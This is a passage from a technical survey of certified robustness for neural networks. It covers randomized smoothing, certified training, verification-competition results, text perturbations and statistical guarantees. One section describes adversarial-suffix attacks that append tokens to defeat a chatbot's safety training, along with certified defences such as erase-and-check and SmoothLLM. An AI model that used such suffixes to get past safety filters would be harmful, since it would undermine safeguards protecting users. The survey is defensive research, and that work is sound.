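The second step needs fresh copies because a class that came first in the first sample partly by chance would have an inflated share in that sample. If the first step picks the wrong class, the bound will usually fall below one half and the certifier will abstain.

The bound in the third step comes from the binomial distribution. If k of the n copies vote for the class, p is the share at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α. With σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 99,000 votes out of 100,000, p is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.145, slightly below the 1.16 it would be if the share were known to be 0.99. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 0.99.

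Sampling also limits the radius. When all n copies agree, the bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is about 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. This limit rises very slowly with n. It is about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all in agreement.

### What the certificate covers

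The certificate applies to g, not to f. In the interval example, f predicts B at x = 0, while g predicts A and its prediction of A is certified. A smoothing certificate therefore gives no guarantee about f to a tester who plans to deploy f on its own.

Someone who deploys g has to hold a vote for every prediction, although a prediction takes far fewer copies than a certificate. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns g's true answer or abstains, except with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's true answer but may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure abstains.

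The certifier can also issue a false certificate, with probability at most α for each input. At α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 inputs would produce at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct a certified accuracy for these errors. For a certified accuracy of 49% measured on 500 images, their formula gives a lower bound of about 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

Hu and colleagues argue that even an error probability below 0.1% rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The first objection holds wherever a guarantee must be absolute. The second is weaker, at least for unanimous votes, because the ceiling on the radius depends only on α^(1/n), where α is the error probability and n is the number of samples. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many samples for the same radius.

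### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing was the first method to produce certificates on full-size ImageNet photographs. Because the theorem holds for any f, the network can be as large as the tester's computing resources allow. Researchers have since extended the idea to language models.

The base network has to classify noisy images well, which ordinary networks don't do. A full-size ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, more than 160 times the radius of 1.16 that it can certify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without noise, most with certified accuracies near the 10% expected from guessing. Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images so that the network would learn to classify noisy ones. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, they certified 49% of ImageNet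 test images, compared with 16% for PixelDP, an earlier smoothing defence with a looser theorem.

A later alternative puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies to the two together as f, so the certificate remains valid however badly the denoiser works. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. They matched σ to a noise level the model was trained on, ran a single denoising step, and passed the result to a pretrained classifier. Neither network needed further training. A single step also gave higher accuracy than the usual many steps, perhaps because each extra step adds noise and destroys some information about the original image.

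The denoised images still differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on, and two later methods address this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, add a round of local smoothing after the denoiser, and report raising the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36% to 53%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes the denoised images as misleading as possible, then train the classifier on those images.

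The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the noise level σ in brackets. All three rows use α = 0.001 or follow the same procedure.

| Method | Copies per image | Images tested | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise, 2019 | 100,000 | 500 | 49% (0.25) | 37% (0.5) | 19% (1) | 12% (1) |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% (0.25) | 54.3% (0.5) | 29.5% (1) | 13.1% (1) |
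| Denoiser and misleading noise, 2025 | 10,000 | 100 | 74% (0.5) | 64% (0.5) | 40% (1) | 29% (1) |

The gain from 2019 to 2022 is large at small radii and almost disappears at ε = 3, where an earlier method without a denoiser had already reached 23.4%. Part of the gain comes from a much stronger classifier that had seen extra training data. The figures for 2025 come from only 100 images, so a result of 74% has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues' baseline, a denoiser with a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images, reached 68% at ε = 0.5 and 22% at ε = 3. The advantage over this baseline at small radii could therefore be partly due to chance.

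Even so, at ε = 1 the 2025 method certifies nearly three times the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached. But LipNeXt needs only one forward pass per image, and its certificates have no sampling error.

Some papers summarise progress by the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average. A classifier that always returns the same class gets unanimous votes, so its radius on the images it classifies correctly grows with σ and with the number of samples. The average also rises more with improvements on easy images than on hard ones. Raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds about 1.4σ to the radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.25σ. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods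 raised the average while making networks less robust on hard images. They recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares instead.

### The cost of sampling

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' certifier took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Adding a denoiser increases the computation per noisy copy. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a faster processor, so a certificate from 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

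One way to reduce the computation is to train a second model to predict the radius. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compared such predictions with the sampled radii for three networks and two noise levels. The predictions were too high on 19% to 23% of test inputs, by an average of 27% to 37%. Because a predicted radius can be too high, it is an estimate, like a CLEVER score, and not a certificate.

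*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a local linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and a nearly tenfold speed-up. But noise with a length in the hundreds can move an input to where the local approximation is wrong, so these accuracies are comparable with those from counted votes only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

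### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ raises the maximum radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network had a standard accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. At σ = 0.5 it certified 29% of images at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2, because the maximum with 100,000 copies is about 1.9. At σ = 1 it certified 19% at radius 2, but only 33% at radius 1, compared with 37% at σ = 0.5.

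Too much noise can stop g from predicting a class anywhere. Suppose f assigns class A to every input within distance 1 of some centre, and class B everywhere else. In one dimension, g predicts A at the centre as long as σ is below about 1.48. In 30 dimensions the noise vectors are typically longer, and *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calculates that the certified radius at the centre falls to zero at σ = 0.184. Above that σ, g never predicts A. A classifier whose classes occupy small enclosed regions therefore loses more from smoothing than one with broad regions.

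Using little noise for inputs near a decision boundary and more for the rest would help. But the proof assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that in high dimension even small differences in σ weaken the certificate. For an ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length within 1 or 2 of 194. Raising σ by 1% moves the typical length to about 196, so the two noise distributions hardly overlap. Votes counted under one distribution therefore give almost no information about votes under the other.

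*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping σ constant near each input. A smoothed model with a fixed noise level first chooses σ for the input, and its certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same σ. A second smoothed classifier then uses that σ to predict the class. The final radius cannot exceed the distance over which the choice of σ is certified. The method splits the allowed error probability equally between the two models, and each needs its own samples.

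### Why radii shrink in other norms

The theorem's ℓ2 radius R also implies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, because changing each of d input values by at most e produces an ℓ2 change of at most e√d. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 becomes about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, but only about 0.76/255 on ImageNet. To certify the common limit of 8/255 on ImageNet this way, R would have to be about 12.2. With 100,000 copies, that requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

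A different noise distribution might be expected to do better, since Gaussian noise is suited to the ℓ2 norm. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that this doesn't help much if the noise is independent and identically distributed across input values. Their argument uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values:

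1. The noise in different values partly cancels, so the sum of the noise has a standard deviation of σ√d, not σd.
2. An attacker can move every value in the same direction by e, which shifts the sum by the full amount, ed.
3. To shift the sum by k standard deviations, the attacker therefore needs only e = kσ/√d.

For a given pair of vote shares, a shift of a fixed number k of standard deviations is enough to change the majority, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/√d. The same attack, which changes each coordinate by e, has an ℓ2 length of e√d = kσ, which doesn't depend on d. For an ℓp norm with p above 2, the length is kσ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), and Kumar and colleagues' bound shrinks at that rate. The sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever distribution the terms have, so changing the noise distribution gains little. Uniform noise is worse, with an ℓ∞ limit that shrinks like 1/d.

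*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to noise that need not be independent across pixels. If a noise distribution gives ℓ∞ robustness at radius ε for every base classifier, its variance in 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to dε², so in a large enough image the noise hides the content.

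Higher resolution also lets an image tolerate more noise, which offsets part of this. If a classifier first averages every block of 2 × 2 pixels, the standard deviation of the independent noise halves, so σ can double without changing any vote share. The certified ℓ2 radius then doubles too, as Cohen and colleagues prove. Since the image has four times as many values, √d also doubles, and the implied ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Extra pixels are therefore harmless when they only repeat what a smaller image shows, but they become a problem when the classifier needs fine detail that the larger noise would hide.

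*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar limit for the ℓ2 norm, equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows roughly like σ√d, so the limit stays at about 5σ, and certified ℓ2 radii need not shrink as d grows if σ stays the same.

### Other noise and more information about the network

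Despite the results on dimension, other noise distributions can still help with norms below ℓ2. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists earlier results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1, where certified accuracy is 59.4% for uniform noise and 38.8% for the better of two methods with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. At radius 3, the figures are 29.2% and 7.1%. Noise can also be discrete. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee for any pair of noise distributions and uses it against attackers who change labels in the training data.

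All these limits concern the worst base classifier that fits the vote shares. Real networks rarely decide by adding up all the pixels, so a certifier that uses more information about f can exclude some of the worst cases. The simplest extra information is the runner-up's vote share. Suppose the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%. With the one-sided formula, the certifier has to abstain because 45% is below one half, but with σ = 0.5 the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.29. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the runner-up's share matters most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes. Cohen and colleagues left it out because in their experiments most of the remaining votes usually went to one other class.

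Another approach measures both the vote share at x and how fast it changes there. Li and colleagues rank the resulting certificates as tighter than those based on the vote share alone, and both kinds scale to ImageNet.

Double sampling counts votes under a second noise distribution. Suppose a class has a vote share of 0.9 at σ = 0.5. If f had the flat boundary from the proof, that boundary would be 0.64 from the input, and the share at σ = 0.25 would be about 99.5%. A measured share clearly above 99.5% shows that f is not the worst case, which allows a larger radius. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), this was the only approach by then proven to be able to ease the problem of dimension.

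## The accuracy and model sizes that certification reaches today

Unlike smoothing, methods that compute output bounds need no samples, but they leave many inputs undecided on networks trained without certification in mind. Certified training builds the bounds into the training objective. The resulting networks are much easier to verify, but they classify fewer images correctly.

### Training on the worst-case bound

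Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that rises as the score of the true class falls relative to the others. With two classes, the usual loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the margin of the true class. (Training images have labels, so the true class is available.)

The ideal training objective for robustness is the robust loss, the largest loss at any input in the perturbation set. Computing it is as hard as exact verification (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*), so training has to use an approximation. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attacked version of each training image, which can underestimate the robust loss because the attack may miss the worst change. Certified training uses the loss at a lower bound on the margin, which can overestimate the robust loss but never underestimate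 it.

In the worked example from the earlier sections, with ε = 0.4, the margin at A is 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.34. The true minimum margin is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.64 if an attack finds it. The interval bound is −0.7, which gives a loss of 1.10.

Certified training can reduce the interval loss of 1.10 without making the network more robust. A network with the margin ReLU(2x₂) − 0.1 has the same margin at A and the same true minimum, but its interval bound equals that minimum, 0.1, so its interval loss is only 0.64. The bound is exact because this network does not send x₁ through two neurons whose outputs later cancel. Training on interval bounds favours such networks, which restricts what the trained network can compute. De Palma and colleagues note that networks trained purely on loose bounds are easy to verify but have poor standard accuracy.

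### Why interval bounds often train better than tighter ones

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than intervals, so its loss is usually closer to the robust loss. But De Palma and colleagues cite earlier findings that tighter bounds make the training problem harder to solve.

One difficulty is that a tiny change in the weights can make CROWN's limits jump, because of how it chooses the lower line of a ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from −1 to u. While u is below 1, CROWN uses the line 0, which gives a lower limit of 0 on the neuron's output. Once u reaches 1, it switches to the line z, and the limit drops to −1. Training follows the gradient, which describes only gradual changes and doesn't account for the jump. The interval limit is 0 whether u is below or above 1.

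Interval bounds are also quick to compute, which matters because training recomputes them many times for every image. Researchers usually start with ε at zero and raise it gradually to the target, which keeps training stable.

### Mixing an attack loss with an interval loss

De Palma and colleagues propose a simple compromise called MTL-IBP. Its loss is

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss,

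where α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. With α = 0.25, the loss at A is 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 1.10, or about 0.76. The attack is usually a single gradient step from a random starting point, so it adds little computation.

When α is close to 0, the network can be too hard for even a complete verifier to verify. Raising α toward 1 lets even a simple verifier certify many inputs, but standard accuracy falls. A less precise verifier needs a larger α, so the best value depends on the verifier used on the finished network.

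De Palma and colleagues found that the best α isn't always the one that brings the loss closest to the robust loss. The worked example suggests why. If the attack finds the true minimum, α = 0 gives exactly the robust loss, but the loss then doesn't reward tightening the interval bound.

The form of the mixture seems to matter less than being able to adjust it. One alternative mixes the margins instead of the losses, and another, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box around the altered image. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that such methods reach roughly the same certified robustness.

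### What certified training achieves

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. All are seven-layer convolutional networks, and three are wider versions of the others. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, describes the networks as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results below for ℓ∞ changes. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

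| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
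| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Training for a larger ε lowers both standard and certified accuracy. When the target ε rises from 2/255 to 8/255, the standard-width CIFAR-10 network loses 26 percentage points of standard accuracy, and its certified accuracy falls by almost half.

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts. Its true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the narrower network, so either network could be more robust. At 8/255, there are few timeouts, and most of the images without a certificate are either misclassified or have a known counterexample. A better verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most about 1.3 points.

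Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and these took more than 830 hours of computing time. The competition used 60 of the checks, and Kaulen deliberately chose many hard ones, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple, which doesn't split cases, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

The Lipschitz networks described earlier strike a different balance between accuracy and certification on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255, which is almost the full range of an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255. The best LipNeXt result at that ℓ2 radius is about 9 points more accurate than the seven-layer network, but its certified accuracy is about 10 points lower.

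### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are harder to compare with certified ones, because their reported accuracy is usually the share of images on which a particular attack fails. De Palma and colleagues note that formal guarantees for such networks take too long to compute. On ImageNet, they cite 57.70% accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255. The best certified accuracy was 9.54% at only ε = 1/255, on a version of ImageNet with smaller images.

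Those figures predate the 2026 networks and differ in ε and image size, so the 48-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof. Part of the gap comes from robust images that no verifier can certify, and part from images on which a stronger attack would succeed.

In Salman and colleagues' MNIST results at ε = 0.1, the network trained for easy certification had a certified accuracy of 85.6%, while the network trained against attacks had a true robust accuracy of at most 83.8%. On this small problem, certified training therefore produced a network that was more robust as well as easier to verify. The same may not happen on harder images, where networks trained for certification lose much more standard accuracy.

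### Parameter count and difficulty

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), while the vision transformers have at most 76,000. A transformer is a network built around attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of an input. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance but only 61.5% of the transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues' results for α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks show how little the parameter count predicts:

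| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | One pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
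| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

Some VGG-16 properties allow changes to every value in the image, but others allow changes to only one pixel. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and there are 64 neurons for each position. One pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of about 3.2 million first-layer neurons. The effect spreads through later layers, but small changes to a few pixels leave most neurons stable, and stable neurons need neither relaxation nor splitting. The published totals don't show how many of the 18 instances allowed changes to every pixel, so a perfect score doesn't mean that verifiers can handle ordinary ℓ∞ robustness on ImageNet.

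Other programs also did well on VGG-16. Vibecheck solved 16 instances, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved 15 each. Of the 200 transformer instances, Vibecheck solved 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT claimed to solve all 200, but that benchmark is unlikely to expose false proofs (see the section on exact verification).

The shares of instances solved are not directly comparable, because the transformer benchmark excludes images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. It also limits each instance to 100 seconds, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16. But the transformers are simplified, with only two or three layers and a normalisation step that is easier to bound than the usual one. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the benchmark allows ℓ∞ changes of just 1/255.

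Attention is difficult to bound because it multiplies values that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual relaxation. If x is at least l_x, and y lies between l_y and u_y, then

l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

When both x and y range from −r to r, these limits on the product xy at x = y = 0 are −r² and r², although the product is zero. Doubling the ranges quadruples the possible error, whereas doubling the input range of a ReLU only doubles its error. Attention also uses the softmax function, which exponentiates a set of scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The verifier must relax the exponentials and the division separately, and each relaxation adds to the error.

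Better relaxations are still reducing these errors. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use adjustable bounds for transformers, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. They report verifying many instances that earlier methods could not, and their bounds' advantage in tightness grows with network depth.

### Defining a change to a text

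Language models have the same problem at a larger scale, and certifying them also requires deciding what counts as a small change to a text. A word can't be changed by 1/255 the way a pixel value can, so the perturbation set has to list the allowed edits or describe a region in the numerical space where the model represents text.

One option is to let each word be replaced by a listed synonym. If every word in a ten-word sentence has five synonyms, there are 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. Running the model on all of them is impractical, but a verifier can check them together. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The verifier encloses the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box and computes bounds for all the boxes at once. *NLP Verification* (2024) groups existing methods for text into interval bounds, zonotopes and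 smoothing, and notes that zonotopes give tighter bounds than intervals.

Inserting or deleting a word is harder to certify, because every later word moves to a new position. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2024) proposes a verifier called ARC-Tran for edits of any kind, including those that change the text's length. It uses the equivalence in the title to treat a transformer like a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. The equivalence applies to single-layer transformers, while GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has twelve layers.

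Another option is to prove robustness for every point in a region around a sentence's embedding. If the region is a ball of radius ε, the proof may cover no text except the original. Casadio argues in *ANTONIO* that balls small enough to verify are very unlikely to contain an unseen sentence, so the proof adds nothing to a measurement of the network's accuracy.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses boxes built from actual rewordings. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers altered characters and words in each sentence and used a language model to rephrase the whole sentence. They embedded all the versions with Sentence-BERT and took the smallest box containing the embeddings. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label. One of the two classifiers recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other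 recognises medical queries.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The limit was 20 seconds per instance. These proofs cover the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not Sentence-BERT. A new rewording has a guarantee only if its embedding falls inside the box. Conversely, a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, so the 61% of boxes with counterexamples don't necessarily represent sentences that the system would misread.

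### Certificates against added suffixes

An attacker who wants a chatbot to answer a harmful request can append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen to defeat the model's safety training. This attack has a clear perturbation set, the original request followed by any suffix of up to d tokens.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) covers the whole set with a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, a program that labels prompts as harmful or safe:

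1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the filter recognises a harmful request without a suffix, the procedure also rejects that request with up to d tokens appended, because one of the shortened versions it checks is the original request. The proof requires no bounds on the filter's network, so it works for a filter of any size. With d = 20, the procedure runs the filter up to 21 times.

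The certificate gives no protection if the filter misses the original request, and checking shortened versions of a prompt can cause false alarms. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" is harmless, but one of its shortened versions is "How do I kill". The certificate also doesn't cover tokens inserted elsewhere. If an attacker can insert 10 tokens anywhere in a prompt, bringing it to 50 tokens, a similar procedure has to try every way to remove up to 10 of the 50, which produces more than 13 billion versions.

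Smoothing gives weaker guarantees against suffixes because it requires a majority of votes. If the filter votes on the same 21 versions, an 11-token suffix is still partly present in 11 of them, so the attacker may control a majority. Voting can therefore certify against suffixes of at most 10 tokens, while erase-and-check covers up to 20. Even with shorter suffixes, many of the remaining votes come from versions that have lost part of the original request, and these versions may no longer look harmful.

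Other smoothing methods change tokens or characters at random instead of removing tokens from the end. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified three such defences on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The average certified suffix was 6.57 tokens long when the noise masked tokens and 6.41 when it replaced them with random ones. SmoothLLM, which changes characters, reached 5.26 characters, roughly the length of one English word. The paper doesn't compare these figures with erasure certificates, because the perturbation sets differ.

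SmoothLLM performs much better against known attacks than its certified radius suggests. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length, or replacing a continuous stretch of that size, cut the attack's success rate below 1%. Those suffixes came from an attack that didn't anticipate random changes, so the result is evidence that they are fragile but doesn't prove that every suffix is.

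### Guarantees about probabilities

A statistical certificate puts an upper limit on how often a model fails, rather than covering every prompt. A tester draws prompts at random from a chosen distribution, such as random rewordings of a question, and counts the failures. If 3,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The tester only needs to run the model, not compute bounds through its layers. NNV and n2v, two of the competition's entrants, include similar probabilistic methods.

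This is a weaker guarantee than smoothing gives, because even a correct statistical certificate allows some changes to cause failures. If up to 0.1% of the 60 million versions of the ten-word sentence can fail, there could be as many as 60,000 failures, and an attacker needs only one. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled.

*BEAVER* (2025) considers the randomness in a model's responses instead. It notes that researchers generally consider large language models too big for sound verification. Its method searches the possible responses and checks every one whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. The check can be any deterministic program that reads a complete response. The paper proves that its search order reaches a given tolerance in the fewest possible runs of the model.

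Because probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 1,000 responses can each have a probability above 0.001. But a 100-token response has a probability of only about 0.00003 even if each token has a probability of 0.9. The tolerance therefore has to be very small to cover long responses, and the responses below it can still have a large total probability. Checking the responses to a fixed prompt also gives no guarantee for a reworded version of it.

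### Bounds for GPT-type models

Some researchers propagate bounds through entire language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and colleagues use CORA, a zonotope-based verifier whose bounds are sound but get looser with each layer. They also cite ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values when verifying large GPT models, which the developers of NeuralSAT proposed in 2026.

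*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives results for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The method aims to prove that the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. It builds zonotopes from the model's Jacobian, which contains the rates at which the outputs change with the inputs. Computing the Jacobian for the scores of all 50,257 tokens would take too much computation, so the method builds the zonotope for a smaller group.

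At ε = 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This result depends on a safety multiplier of 2. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54%, but checks found unsound results, which disappeared at 2. No errors turned up in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, but those checks used only 150 different samples. Unless a separate proof justifies the multiplier, the result is an estimate, like a CLEVER score, and not a certificate.

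Casadio's objection applies to these regions too, since regions this small are unlikely to contain the embeddings of any other text. Each guarantee also covers only one token, so a 100-token response needs 100 proofs if the model always picks the most likely token. Even if each proof had an independent 99% chance of success, all 100 would succeed for only about 37% of responses. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current chat models, and none of these methods can yet guarantee what those models will write when a user freely rewords a request.

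## How test inputs are ranked without certificates

A tester can rank inputs without proving anything about them, even for networks that no verifier can handle. Most methods compute a score for each unlabelled input and sort by it. Many of these scores take almost no extra computation, so a ranking based on certificates would have to be more useful to justify the computation it needs.

### Measuring a ranking

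To test a ranking method, researchers hide the labels of an already labeled set of inputs. They rank the inputs, reveal the labels in that order, and measure how early the misclassified inputs appear.

Suppose a network misclassifies two of five inputs, and a method ranks those two first and third. The number of errors found after each label is 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, which adds up to 8. A perfect ranking would put the errors first and second, giving 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which adds up to 9. The ratio of the two totals, 8/9 or about 0.89, is called RAUC (ratio of the area under the curve). For N inputs and k errors, the perfect total is Nk − k(k − 1)/2. RAUC-500 applies the same measure to the first 500 inputs in the ranking, which is closer to a real labelling budget.

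The other common measure is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. If the errors are at positions o₁ to o_k, then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k)/(kN) + 1/(2N).

For the same list, this is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7.

The two measures have different scales. A random order has an expected APFD of 0.5 at any error rate, but the best possible APFD is 1 minus half the error rate, which is 0.8 here. A perfect ranking always has a RAUC of 1, but a random order of a large pool scores about 1/(2 − error rate). That is close to 0.5 when errors are rare and 0.83 when 80% of predictions are wrong, so a high RAUC may reflect a high error rate rather than a good ranking. Some papers rescale APFD so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1, which changes the 0.7 above to 0.83.

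### Scores from the class probabilities

A classifier usually converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The simplest ranking methods use only these probabilities. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed the score

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²),

where p₁ to p_C are the probabilities of the C classes. If we drew two classes at random according to these probabilities, this would be the chance that they differ. The score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

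Take two inputs with the probabilities (0.52, 0.48, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The DeepGini score is 1 − (0.2704 + 0.2304), or about 0.50, for the first and 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56 for the second, so DeepGini ranks the second input higher. Other scores can reverse that order:

| Score | Formula | (0.52, 0.48, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 1 − sum of p² | 0.50 | 0.56 |
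| Entropy | −(sum of p ln p) | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Highest probability | 1 − p of the top class | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Probability margin | 1 − (top p − second p) | 0.96 | 0.60 |

DeepGini and entropy rise when the probability spreads over many classes, while the probability margin depends only on the two most likely classes. This margin resembles the one in a certificate but uses probabilities instead of raw class scores. With only two classes, all four scores rank inputs in the same order because each depends only on the top probability.

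Monte Carlo dropout takes more computation than methods that run the network once per input, because the tester runs it many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. The tester ranks an input higher the more the predictions disagree.

### Scores from inside the network

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. It treats the values of the neurons in a hidden layer as coordinates. The distance-based version, which Byun and colleagues adapted for ranking, finds the training input of the predicted class nearest to the test input, then divides the distance between them by the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class. If the second distance is 8, a test input 2 away from that training input scores 0.25 and one 6 away scores 0.75. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training inputs fill the region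 around the test input.

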